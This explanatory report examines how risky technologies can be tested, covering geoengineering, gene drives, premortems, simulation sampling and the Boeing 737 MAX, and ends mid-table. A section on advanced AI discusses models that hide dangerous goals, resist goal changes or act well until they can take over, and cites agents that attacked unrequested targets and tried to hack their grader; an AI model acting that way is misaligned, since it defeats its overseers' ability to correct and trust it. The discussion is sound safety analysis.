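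MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011) replied in *Can we test geoengineering?* that deployment below full scale could provide meaningful tests within a decade. They used a climate model to calculate how testers could trade a test's strength against its length. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both describe years of releases that would affect the whole planet. A weaker test would probably do less damage, but people everywhere would still be exposed. Testers would also learn the effect on average temperature sooner than the effect on regional rainfall, which matters more to farmers.

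Stopping would also be difficult. In climate models, the Earth warms much faster after the releases end abruptly than it would have without them. The 2010 critics expected the industries and workers involved to lobby for the programme to continue, which is another example of the Collingridge dilemma.

### Gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic modification that spreads through a wild population by itself. Normally, a parent with one copy of a gene passes it to about half of its offspring. A common kind of drive carries instructions for an enzyme that cuts the matching chromosome at the same position. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. The parent's reproductive cells then have two copies, so nearly all its offspring inherit the drive.

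The spread is fast. Let q be the share of chromosomes that carry the drive. If copying never fails and the drive does its carriers no harm, an offspring escapes it only by inheriting a chromosome without it from both parents, which has a probability of (1 − q)². The share in the next generation is therefore:

q′ = 1 − (1 − q)²

If the drive starts on 1 per cent of the population's chromosomes, it is on more than a quarter of them after five generations, 72 per cent after seven and 99 per cent after nine. A mosquito generation takes a few weeks. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 1 per cent. Real drives would spread more slowly, because copying sometimes fails, resistance can evolve, and drives that suppress a population harm their carriers.

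The World Health Organization's guidance on modified mosquitoes divides testing into four phases: laboratory studies, confined trials, staged open releases, and monitoring after deployment. For a gene drive, the hard step is moving from a confined trial to an open release. Researchers cannot learn from caged mosquitoes how the drive will spread from village to village, and a successful drive may not stay in the village where it is first released. Testers could start on a remote island. Some researchers are designing drives that would die out after a limited number of generations, which would make a staged trial more realistic.

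Target Malaria, an international research project, has approached the problem by testing simpler mosquitoes first. In 2019 it released genetically modified sterile males in the village of Bana, Burkina Faso. *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa* calls this a stepping stone that was not meant to reduce malaria. The modified males did not live as long or travel as far as normal males, according to Keele University's *First-ever release of genetically modified sterile male mosquitoes*.

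On August 11, 2025, the project released about 16,000 male mosquitoes in another village, Souroukoudingan. Researchers had modified them to have almost exclusively male offspring, according to *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025). These mosquitoes did not carry a gene drive, though using one was the project's long-term aim. *Release of genetically modified mosquitoes* (Target Malaria, 2025) describes the release as part of research into how well genetic modification might work against malaria.

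In July, the national biosafety and environmental agencies had authorised the release, and an ethics committee had approved it. The villages involved had also agreed, according to Target Malaria (2025). On August 18, a week after the release, the authorities told the team to suspend all activities, and on August 22 the research ministry ended the project in Burkina Faso. Officials sealed the facilities that held modified mosquitoes and said they would destroy the remaining samples, according to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025). A Burkinabè coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release.

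The government could end this trial largely because the mosquitoes carried no gene drive. Sealing a laboratory would not have removed a drive from the wild. The two releases could teach researchers how modified males survive and how to work with villagers, but not how a drive spreads, because sterile males leave no offspring and the 2025 males would have passed on their modification through ordinary inheritance. The ability to spread makes a gene drive risky, and it remains untested in the wild until the first release of a drive, which may be irreversible.

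### Harm that takes decades to appear

Some harms appear long after a trial has ended. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriages. A controlled trial published in 1953 found that it did not work, but many doctors kept prescribing it. In 1971 doctors in Boston linked DES to a rare vaginal cancer in women whose mothers had taken it while pregnant with them. The women fell ill mostly in their teens and early twenties.

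About 800 women took DES in the 1953 trial, so they would have had roughly 400 daughters. Later estimates put the risk of this cancer at about 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters. Even if the researchers had followed every daughter for decades, they would have had only about a one in three chance of seeing even one case. They would also have needed to think of examining the children after they grew up. Doctors noticed the cancer because it was so rare in young women that a handful of cases at one hospital stood out. A similar increase in a common cancer could have gone unnoticed.

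Testers can sometimes look for early signs of a slow harm, such as changes in cells, but only if they already suspect what the harm will be.

### One chance with very capable AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who research the dangers of advanced AI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that trials on weaker AI systems cannot cover the case that matters most, an AI that could kill everyone and resist people's attempts to change its goals. In their view, developers have to align the AI, meaning give it goals compatible with what people want, before it gains these abilities, and the alignment must still hold afterward.

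In online material for their book, quoted by a commenter under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI's safety to testing whether a colleague called Bob would make a safe dictator. Bob could practise as mock dictator of a small town, but the townspeople could still throw him out, so good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could instead simulate an opportunity to seize power and watch how the AI reacts. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would need a theory of the AI's mind to know whether the simulation resembled a real opportunity, and that nobody could fully test this theory beforehand.

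*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* argues that the ability to correct mistakes is likely to be fragile. Its example is Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars that could receive software updates from Earth. In 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the lander's ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates, and NASA lost it.

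An alignment researcher in the discussion of *A non-review* replies that there will be many Bobs, because developers release a series of increasingly capable models and gradually give them larger jobs. A model with dangerous goals would have to hide them perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. The researcher expects failures to grow in size, so if the result is disaster, people will have "had many shots and missed them all". A commenter on *Irretrievability* quotes Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who argues that developers may have to succeed on the first critical attempt but can still learn a lot from earlier experiments. He thinks Yudkowsky often conflates having to succeed on that attempt with being unable to learn much before it.

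Defenders of the one-chance argument accept that people can learn from earlier failures but doubt that the lessons will carry over. *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, so there may be no unmistakable warning. Developers could also fix every failure they see and still miss a model that behaves well only because it has no chance of winning yet.

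The disagreement depends on whether a real chance to take over would change an AI's behaviour in a way that earlier models had given no sign of. A change of setting does not always matter. One commenter on *A non-review* notes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. But an AI able to overpower people would have a new option, which the machine does not get by moving to Australia.

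Some AI failures have already been visible. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. This supports the view that some warnings will come early, but it does not show that developers' repairs will work on much stronger systems, or that every dangerous model will be so careless. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven because nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. That seems right, but developers who propose to go ahead need answers to the same questions.

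### A waiting period between models

The step-by-step reply is strongest when the steps are small and people have time to learn from each one. Ball reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, compared studying the alignment risks of 2023's models to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The comparison suggests that lessons carry over poorly between distant generations of models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

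In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined possible legislation, including a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a much more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will wait only 14 days for now, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), though Amodei said this could increase.

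Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the idea but wanted a longer wait. Lifland's group modelled how much later two milestones would arrive if developers observed the wait after every improvement. These are its median estimates, which are very uncertain:

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
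|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. Häggström optimistically assumes that six more generations of models would follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly, so the waits would add only 12 weeks in total. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

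A waiting period gives harm more time to appear, which helps if a new model has faults that people would notice within three months of using it. It does little about the problem Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which a model behaves well because it has no opportunity to take over. Such a model could behave well for 90 days as easily as for 14.

### Consent to experiments on everyone

Medical researchers normally ask each volunteer for informed consent. This works less well when a trial imposes a shared risk. If everyone affected by a new power station had to agree, any one person could veto it, however large the benefit to the rest. People also cannot give informed consent to risks that nobody has identified yet. One engineering ethics textbook proposes that a representative group should consent on behalf of others. If the group must be unanimous, each member still has a veto, and if a majority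 is enough, the outvoted members have not consented.

Testers may not know whom to ask for consent. Mollen (2025), in *Prototype Ethics*, calls this the identification problem. A company that tests a driverless car on public roads cannot list in advance the pedestrians it will pass, and researchers disagree about who belongs to the "community" affected by a gene drive trial. Without such a list, testers also struggle to let people withdraw, compensate them for harm or give extra protection to vulnerable groups.

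An ethicist of technology has therefore replaced individual consent with a broader set of sixteen conditions, adapted from the ethics of medical research:

| Principle | Conditions for an acceptable experiment on society |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks; monitor the experiment; be able to stop or adapt it; contain harm as far as reasonably possible; expand gradually; avoid becoming locked in to the technology; build resilience to surprises |
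| Do good | Have reason to expect benefits for society; make clear who is responsible for what |
| Respect people's autonomy | Inform them; obtain approval from a democratically legitimate body; give them a say in the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Be fair | Protect vulnerable people or leave them out; distribute risks and benefits fairly; avoid irreversible harm where possible, and compensate people if it happens |

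Other moral reasons can outweigh any of these conditions, but the conditions still show what is wrong with some trials. Nobody can withdraw from a test that changes the climate, and a gene drive trial may be impossible to stop. Democratic approval can also be hard to obtain. Target Malaria had official permits and the agreement of the villages, but soldiers had ruled Burkina Faso since 2022, so no elected government issued the permits or reversed them.

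Many public trials of digital technology have not had to meet any such conditions. Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, points out that university scientists usually need ethical approval for research on people, while companies and police forces often do not. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 users to see whether this affected the emotions they expressed. Researchers at Cornell University worked on the study, but the university's ethics board decided that no review was needed because Facebook had run the experiment itself. Mollen warns that others could deliberately avoid review in this way, but does not accuse the Cornell researchers of doing so.

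In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology), Linnet Taylor calls generative AI an extreme case of unregulated experimentation. Developers are building it into basic software that people can hardly avoid, so the boundary between the experiment and ordinary life is unclear. This is a fair criticism of unannounced trials, but releasing a product to everyone at once without a trial exposes more people and does no more to get their consent. Rules that apply only to trials could make skipping them more attractive.

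The European Union's AI Act tries to prevent this by setting requirements that high-risk AI systems must meet before sale and rules for testing them on the public earlier. Article 60 allows these tests for some systems, including ones used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Developers must submit a testing plan to the national authority and get its approval, which in some countries they can assume after 30 days without a reply. A test can last up to six months and be extended once, by up to six more. Developers must protect vulnerable people, report serious incidents, and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

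To obtain consent under Article 61, developers must explain before the test its purpose and length, any likely inconvenience, the right to refuse or leave, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They must also record the consent and give the participant a copy. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles apply from August 2, 2026.

These rules suit a test of hiring software, because the employer knows who has applied. They are harder to apply to a camera system in a busy street, where it is again difficult to identify the people involved. The Act makes an exception for law enforcement if asking for consent would make the test impossible. The police must then ensure that neither the test nor its outcome harms the people involved, and must delete their personal data afterwards. Those people may never learn that they took part, which makes it hard for them to complain if the police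 break the rules.

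## Does imagining a failure in advance help people foresee it?

People can hold a premortem, in which they imagine that their plan has already failed, even if they cannot run a staged trial or have not started one. The exercise takes little time and exposes nobody to harm. Supporters often say it makes people 30 per cent better at identifying the reasons for an outcome, but the experiment behind that figure did not measure this ability.

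### Klein's procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem, which he describes in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007). Once the team has heard the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends the next few minutes independently listing every cause they can think of, including those they would normally keep quiet about to avoid giving offence. They then take turns reading out one cause each, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all. The project manager then uses the list to look for ways to strengthen the plan.

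The two main benefits Klein claims are that people find more causes of failure when they ask what went wrong than when they ask what might go wrong, and that those with doubts feel free to voice them. In one of his examples, a team was preparing software to help military planners organise air campaigns. A man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it, so people on the team knew of both the problem and a solution before the premortem began.

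McDermott (2023) attended one of Klein's sessions as a new graduate and remembers that it got everyone talking. McDermott also remembers feeling pressure to prove they belonged by saying something insightful. That pressure could produce longer lists without making them more accurate.

### The 30 per cent figure

Klein's article says that a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that treating an outcome as already settled improved people's ability "to correctly identify reasons" for it by 30 per cent. Other writers have repeated the figure. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), for example, describes a 30 per cent gain in the ability to identify reasons, but leaves out the word "correctly".

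In the experiment, people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Collins points out in *The premortem* that this does not show they became better at identifying the correct reasons, because the experimenters counted the reasons but did not assess their quality.

A longer list could still be more useful. Suppose a team lists ten possible causes, each with a 2 per cent chance of being the cause of the project's failure. The list then has a 20 per cent chance of including the real cause. Three more equally likely causes would raise this to 26 per cent, which is the improvement Klein describes. But people may well think of the most likely causes first, so the last three would add less. They would also take up some of the project manager's time for dealing with the first ten.

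Even whether a premortem produces more reasons depends on the method it is compared with. When 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, those who did a premortem did not produce significantly more reasons than those who imagined a worst-case scenario. In another experiment, with 82 people and a more complex, unfamiliar plan, the premortem did produce more. The two methods also produced different kinds of reasons, so a team might learn more by using both.

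### Losing confidence in a plan

The best-known test of the premortem itself measured confidence. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a plan for responding to an outbreak of H1N1 flu. Dickinson (2018) reports in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* that some students did a premortem, while others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique or were in a control group. Collins reports that the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

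Veinott and her colleagues thought the premortem worked by making failure seem certain and focusing attention on its causes. They saw the loss of confidence as a benefit, because planners are often overconfident. But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident in the plan, and a premortem that made them doubt a good plan would produce the same drop.

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who imagine or explain a hypothetical event come to consider it more likely, whether or not they learn anything new about it. A team that spends ten minutes explaining a failure might therefore lose confidence even if all its explanations were poor.

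Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, compared imagining failure with imagining success. They gave 53 students a plan for dealing with a possible security breach at their university. Under the plan, everyone had five days to change their email password. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined that it had succeeded or who did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, groups and individuals lost about the same amount of confidence, though a sample that small could easily have missed a modest difference.

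These experiments do not really test Klein's claim about doubters. A student assessing a flu plan has no boss in the room and no career at stake, so has little reason to stay quiet. The main support for the claim is still stories like the one about the laptops. They are plausible, but they come from Klein, who invented the method, and they do not show how often a premortem fails to get anyone to voice doubts.

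### Comparing the list with a real case

Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* came closer to testing whether people find the right causes. It compared premortems with brainstorming among 101 experienced project managers and engineers, who worked in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a contact-detonated torpedo with a proximity fuse, which would set it off near a target. The scenario came from a real project whose planners had missed some serious risks.

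Senior academics judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. They scored every risk for creativity and plausibility, and counted it as a quality risk if it scored above 70 on both. By Collins's account, the premortem teams produced significantly more quality risks, suggested better changes to the plan and were better at finding risks that the original planners had missed.

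This is the best evidence that a premortem can help people identify real dangers, not just list more possible ones. But it concerns only one historical case. The team sizes imply that there were only 17 to 25 teams, split between two methods, and members of the same team influenced one another's answers. Finding a missed risk also doesn't show how many false alarms the teams raised.

The comparison also doesn't show which part of the premortem helped. In Klein's procedure, people write alone before anyone speaks, and research on brainstorming has found that groups think of fewer different ideas than the same number of people working separately. If the brainstorming teams talked from the start, some of the benefit may have come from writing alone first rather than from imagining failure.

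Dickinson describes an earlier experiment, from 2009, with a similar result. In it, 111 auditors from a "Big Four" accounting firm looked for ways fraud could occur. Those who used a premortem identified more risks, and better ones, than those who brainstormed. But none of these experiments followed a new plan to find out whether the causes people listed were the ones that later occurred.

### From the list to a better plan

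A team might foresee a problem and then do nothing about it. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (2023), Roose, Lehman and Veinott studied ten teams, with 68 members in all, at the start of a year-long project to make a computer game. On average, a team found 17.8 reasons its project might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent failure. One common worry was that the game was too complex, with too many levels or branching paths. Most teams proposed solutions, but surprisingly few simplified their design.

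The reasons people give for failure may partly explain this. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four experiments that Gandhi ran with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer on 2,345 people. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Some did a premortem first, while others imagined success, imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise. The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did one were more likely to blame failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, than on their own skill or effort. They were no more likely than the others to act to improve their results.

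These people were working alone on personal tasks, and colleagues might object to such excuses. Still, two of the causes Klein quotes from a large company's premortem were the chief executive's retirement and a government agency's change of policy. Such causes may be real, and a company can prepare for some of them. But a developer who blames careless users or hostile regulators in a premortem may see no reason to change the product.

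Some evidence suggests that premortems improve performance. In a study of 52 army cadets, teams planned and carried out six timed field exercises, using a premortem for half of them and the standard military method for the rest. Teams committed fewer fouls and fixated less when they used the premortem, and they took no longer to plan or finish. The cadets could use their ideas within minutes, whereas the game developers would have had to give up features they wanted.

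Organisations that use premortems are enthusiastic about them. EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and reported that the exercises had greatly improved project teams' ability to identify risks. Such long-running records could help to answer the question that the experiments leave open. Someone could seal each team's list of predicted problems when the project begins, then count how many of the problems that later occurred were on the list and how many listed problems never occurred. A fair test would also need similar projects that used another method, for comparison.

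### Asking language models for the reasons

A language model can write a hundred reasons for failure in seconds without risking a career, but it may not identify which reasons matter. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, using forecasts of 59 college basketball games and 15 other events, such as whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy. They had models make many separate forecasts of each event and looked for the factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed, which they called cruxes. They also asked models to predict these cruxes in advance, using several prompts.

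The models were poor at predicting which questions their forecasts would depend on. Before one game, a model suggested that free throws might be decisive, but the forecasts disagreed about things like how many turnovers one team had forced in an earlier game. The predicted questions matched the actual ones less often than when the researchers combined the two lists and split them at random, so what the models expected to matter differed systematically from what did. This doesn't show that guessing would have worked better, because a random split makes the two lists about as similar as possible. Reading one finished forecast helped identify the questions that mattered, but the researchers had to compare many forecasts to find them all.

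Most of the models were small, so stronger ones might do better. The experiment also tested whether models could foresee their own disagreements rather than events. Reber and colleagues mention another benchmark, CruxBench, which scores a model's chosen question by how far the answer moves a prediction market. The best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for picking a moment at random. Learning the result of a fair coin toss provides 1 bit, so even the best model's questions revealed very little.

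Language models have done better when checking plans for failures. *SIMMER* (2026) tested plans written by language models against a computer model of the world. When GPT-5.4 was prompted to check for possible failures before writing a plan, its plans contained 1.48 fewer failures on average across 100 tasks. Latent failures, which do not show up immediately, accounted for 0.58 of that reduction. Irreversible failures fell by 0.18 per plan, about a third of the original average of 0.55, though the true reduction could have been anywhere from 0.02 to 0.35.

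This result is more informative than a count of reasons because the researchers measured failures in the plans themselves. But they designed both the checks and the benchmark, so the checks may suit the benchmark's failures better than those in everyday life.

### What a team cannot imagine

A premortem can bring out what people know but have not said, and prompt them to combine facts they had considered separately. It cannot supply facts that nobody has. If Thomas Midgley's colleagues had held one in 1928, they might have listed leaks, high costs or competition from another refrigerant, but not damage to the ozone layer, because the chemistry was unknown. The language models in these experiments are similarly limited to their training data and the documents they receive.

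People can sometimes prepare for a failure without understanding its cause. A team preparing the TGN1412 trial, for example, could have imagined all six volunteers in intensive care and asked why staff had dosed the second man before seeing how the first reacted. It could then have decided to wait longer between volunteers, without knowing how human immune cells differ from those of monkeys. This example relies on hindsight, and a real team might have spent its time on other dangers.

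Other failures come from parts interacting, and a team may know how each part behaves without being able to work out what they will do together. Experts could understand a driverless car's brakes, its software and the traffic rules, yet never think of a sequence of events in which the car stops on a railway crossing. This is the main argument for adding a simulation, because a computer can work through millions of sequences, including ones that no expert would think to list, and record those that end badly. Running the technology also removes the need for someone to speak up. The air-campaign team could have discovered its problem by trying the software on one of the field laptops.

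Emergency planners hold large exercises partly for the same reason. But a simulator contains only what its builders know or assume, so a refrigerator simulator built in 1928 would also have left out the ozone layer.

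## How does a simulated environment search for failures, and when can it be trusted?

A simulated premortem environment runs a technology virtually to find out how it would fail. It needs five parts, and a mistake in any of them can hide a failure.

| Part | In a test of a driverless car | How it can hide a failure |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | The car's driving software | Customers get a different version |
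| Model of its surroundings | Roads, vehicles and pedestrians | Simulated drivers brake sooner than real ones |
| Source of scenarios | Recordings of ordinary traffic | Nobody recorded a flooded road |
| Search | A program that chooses when other drivers cut in | It keeps finding the same kind of crash |
| Judge | A rule that counts any damaging contact as a crash | The car forces a cyclist into a ditch without touching the bicycle |

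A simulated environment has to respond to the system being tested. If testers replay a recording of traffic and the driving software brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind will run into it, because a recorded car can't react. Testers therefore need a model of how drivers behave, which is harder to get right. Recordings are still useful as a source of scenarios, and OpenAI has used past conversations in this way to predict the behaviour of new AI models.

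How testers should search depends on what they want to know. Engineers fixing the software need examples of failures, so they can make the other simulated drivers as hostile as they like. People deciding whether to release the car also need to know how often those failures would happen on real roads, since a crash that requires three reckless drivers may be too unlikely to matter. To estimate that, testers have to track how much more dangerous than real life they have made the simulation.

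### Making rare failures common

Suppose that a failure occurs once in a million runs. If p is the failure rate, testers can expect about np failures in n random runs, and chance will typically move that count up or down by about √(np). As a share of the count, the typical error is:

relative error ≈ 1 / √(np)

To bring this down to 10 per cent, testers need to see about 100 failures, which takes about 100 million runs.

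Now suppose that the failure occurs only when a lorry ahead drops its load. This happens in 1 run in 100,000, and the car then crashes one time in ten. Testers can start every run with a falling load. If q is the chance of a crash under that condition, the relative error after n runs is √((1 − q)/(nq)). With q at one in ten, it reaches 10 per cent after about 900 runs. The testers then multiply the two probabilities:

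0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.000001

Testers get the same answer from 900 runs as from 100 million, but only if they know how often lorries drop their loads, which they can't learn from the simulation. If they assume 1 in 100,000 and the true figure is 3 in 100,000, the true crash rate is three times their estimate, however many runs they add.

The testers will also miss every failure that does not involve a falling load. If low sun blinds the camera and causes a crash once in 50,000 runs, the true rate is 21 crashes per million runs, 20 of them from low sun, but the testers will report only one. Adding ordinary random runs would partly protect against this. By the rule of three, 150,000 such runs would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one low-sun crash, provided that the simulator models low sun.

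Importance sampling is a more flexible version of the same idea. Testers make dangerous events more common without forcing them into every run, then give each failure a weight to correct for this:

weight = probability of the run in ordinary use / probability of the run in the test

If a run is 100 times as likely in the test as on the road, a crash in that run gets a weight of one hundredth. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of runs. The estimate is right on average only if every run that could end in failure has some chance of appearing in the test.

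### Virtual traffic for driverless cars

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied importance sampling to traffic. The simulated drivers could change speed or lane every tenth of a second, so even a short drive contained hundreds of choices. If testers altered the odds of every choice, they would have to multiply hundreds of weights, and a few runs with enormous weights could dominate the estimate. The researchers therefore let most vehicles behave like drivers in recorded traffic and made one vehicle perform hostile maneuvers at selected moments.

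A neural network learned when to make the hostile moves. This was difficult because almost nothing in ordinary traffic leads to a crash, so the network could learn nothing from most of the training data. In a preliminary experiment that aimed only to cause as many crashes as possible, a network trained on all the data made no progress. After the researchers discarded the 99.3 per cent of time steps in which no crash was close, the network learned to cause crashes.

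Some of these crashes involved sequences that an expert might not think to list. In one, a vehicle cut in front of the test car and made it brake, which gave a second vehicle room to change lanes 2.8 seconds later and cause a collision. In another, three vehicles boxed the car in.

For the main experiments, the researchers calculated how many runs they would need to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent:

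| Setting | Runs in ordinary simulated traffic | Runs with the hostile vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Busy roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

On the two-lane highway, the software crashed about once in 6 million ordinary runs and once in 310 runs with the hostile vehicle. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed to within the precision of the test. On the tracks, a real car drove while a computer added virtual vehicles to its camera images, so a crash with one damaged nothing.

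The agreement shows that the fast simulation reproduces the results of the slow one, but not that either matches real roads. Feng and colleagues treat their ordinary traffic as representative because they built it from recordings of real driving, but they modelled mainly the road layout and moving vehicles, leaving out conditions such as weather. People may also drive differently around a driverless car than they did in the recordings.

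Researchers are still developing this approach. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes tests that use representative and dangerous situations instead of relying only on total mileage, and cites dense reinforcement learning as evidence that a learning program can actively expose failures. Waymo has run its software through reconstructions of fatal crashes. The United Nations regulation of June 2026 accepts simulation only alongside track tests and real-world trials, which give manufacturers real results to compare with the simulated ones.

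### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

American nuclear weapons are an unusually favourable case for checking a simulator against real results. The United States carried out more than a thousand explosive nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992 under a voluntary moratorium. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, now relies on computer models and other tools. The other tools include subcritical experiments, which produce no nuclear yield. Scientists can check the models against measurements from the earlier explosive tests.

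The head of the NNSA and the directors of the three national weapons laboratories certify every year that there is "no technical reason to conduct nuclear explosive testing", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing*. The American Foreign Service Association's *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?* reports that Jill Hruby, a former head of the NNSA, believes very small nuclear tests would still provide additional information but are not necessary for maintaining the weapons.

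Few simulators can be checked against as many real results as nuclear weapons models. But the old tests support these models only for weapons similar to those detonated. The accurate forecast for the Mike test, for example, was a poor guide to Castle Bravo. Weapons also change as parts age and engineers replace some of them, so the models have to predict how a weapon would behave in a condition that nobody has tested. A company with a new technology has no past tests, so it can't validate a simulator this way until it has run some real trials.

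The moratorium's future is uncertain. In late 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In March 2026 the State Department's top arms control official said the administration was still deciding how to carry out the order and did not rule out full-scale underground explosions, according to Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026).

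On September 30, 2026, the NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to allegations that China is testing in secret. Much of the argument for new tests thus concerns what rival countries are doing rather than whether the American models are accurate.

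### The alarms missing from Boeing's simulator

A simulator can reproduce an aircraft well and still give a misleading result if testers run the wrong scenario. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

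Boeing used a simulator to test what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the company made the stabiliser move as MCAS would, with pilots at the controls. The pilots could see a wheel turning beside them, feel the controls become heavier and notice the nose dropping. Boeing assumed, in line with official guidance, that trained pilots would recognise the problem, respond immediately and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It classed the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

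The trials did not simulate the cause of the movement. On a real flight, a false sensor reading could activate MCAS and would also set off several warnings. The pilot's control column would shake, as it does when an aircraft is close to stalling, and alerts would indicate that the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. Dana Schulze, an NTSB official, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that this was "the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator".

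The fault occurred on three flights:

| Flight | Difference between the two sensors | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° | The crew switched off the automatic stabiliser control and completed the flight |
| Lion Air 610, October 29, 2018 | About 20° | MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes; all 189 people on board died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 10, 2019 | About 59° | The crew apparently switched off the control, then restored it shortly before the crash; all 157 people on board died |

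Boeing's trials provided evidence of how likely pilots were to cope if the stabiliser moved without other alarms. The company also needed to know how likely they were to cope while dealing with several alarms at once. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how the combined alerts could affect pilots' responses. It stressed that it was not analysing the crews' actions.

A more detailed model of the aircraft would not have fixed this by itself. The testers needed to start with a broken sensor and include everything that followed from it. Even then, a few trials might have gone well, because one real crew did cope. If one crew in three would fail, a test of three crews would still miss the problem about 30 per cent of the time.

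Aviation experts had known about the wider difficulty since at least 2002, when a joint FAA and industry study reported that there was no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop ways to check assumptions about pilots' responses, and that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a fault. These steps would help with known faults, but someone would still have to work out what else each fault would set off.

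### Checking a simulator against a real home

*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often commands that passed in a simulator also worked in a real home. An AI agent that runs a home might turn off a heater, check that the command worked and move on to something else. Mistakes with heaters are dangerous, so the researchers tested lights instead. They ran the same commands in a simulator and in the home, with a camera pointed at the lights. They discarded sessions in which changing daylight made it hard to tell from the camera footage whether the lights were on.

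The simulator approved all 240 trials in the main set. How many of those approvals were wrong depended on the definition of success:

| Definition of success | Real failures among the 240 approvals |
|---|---|
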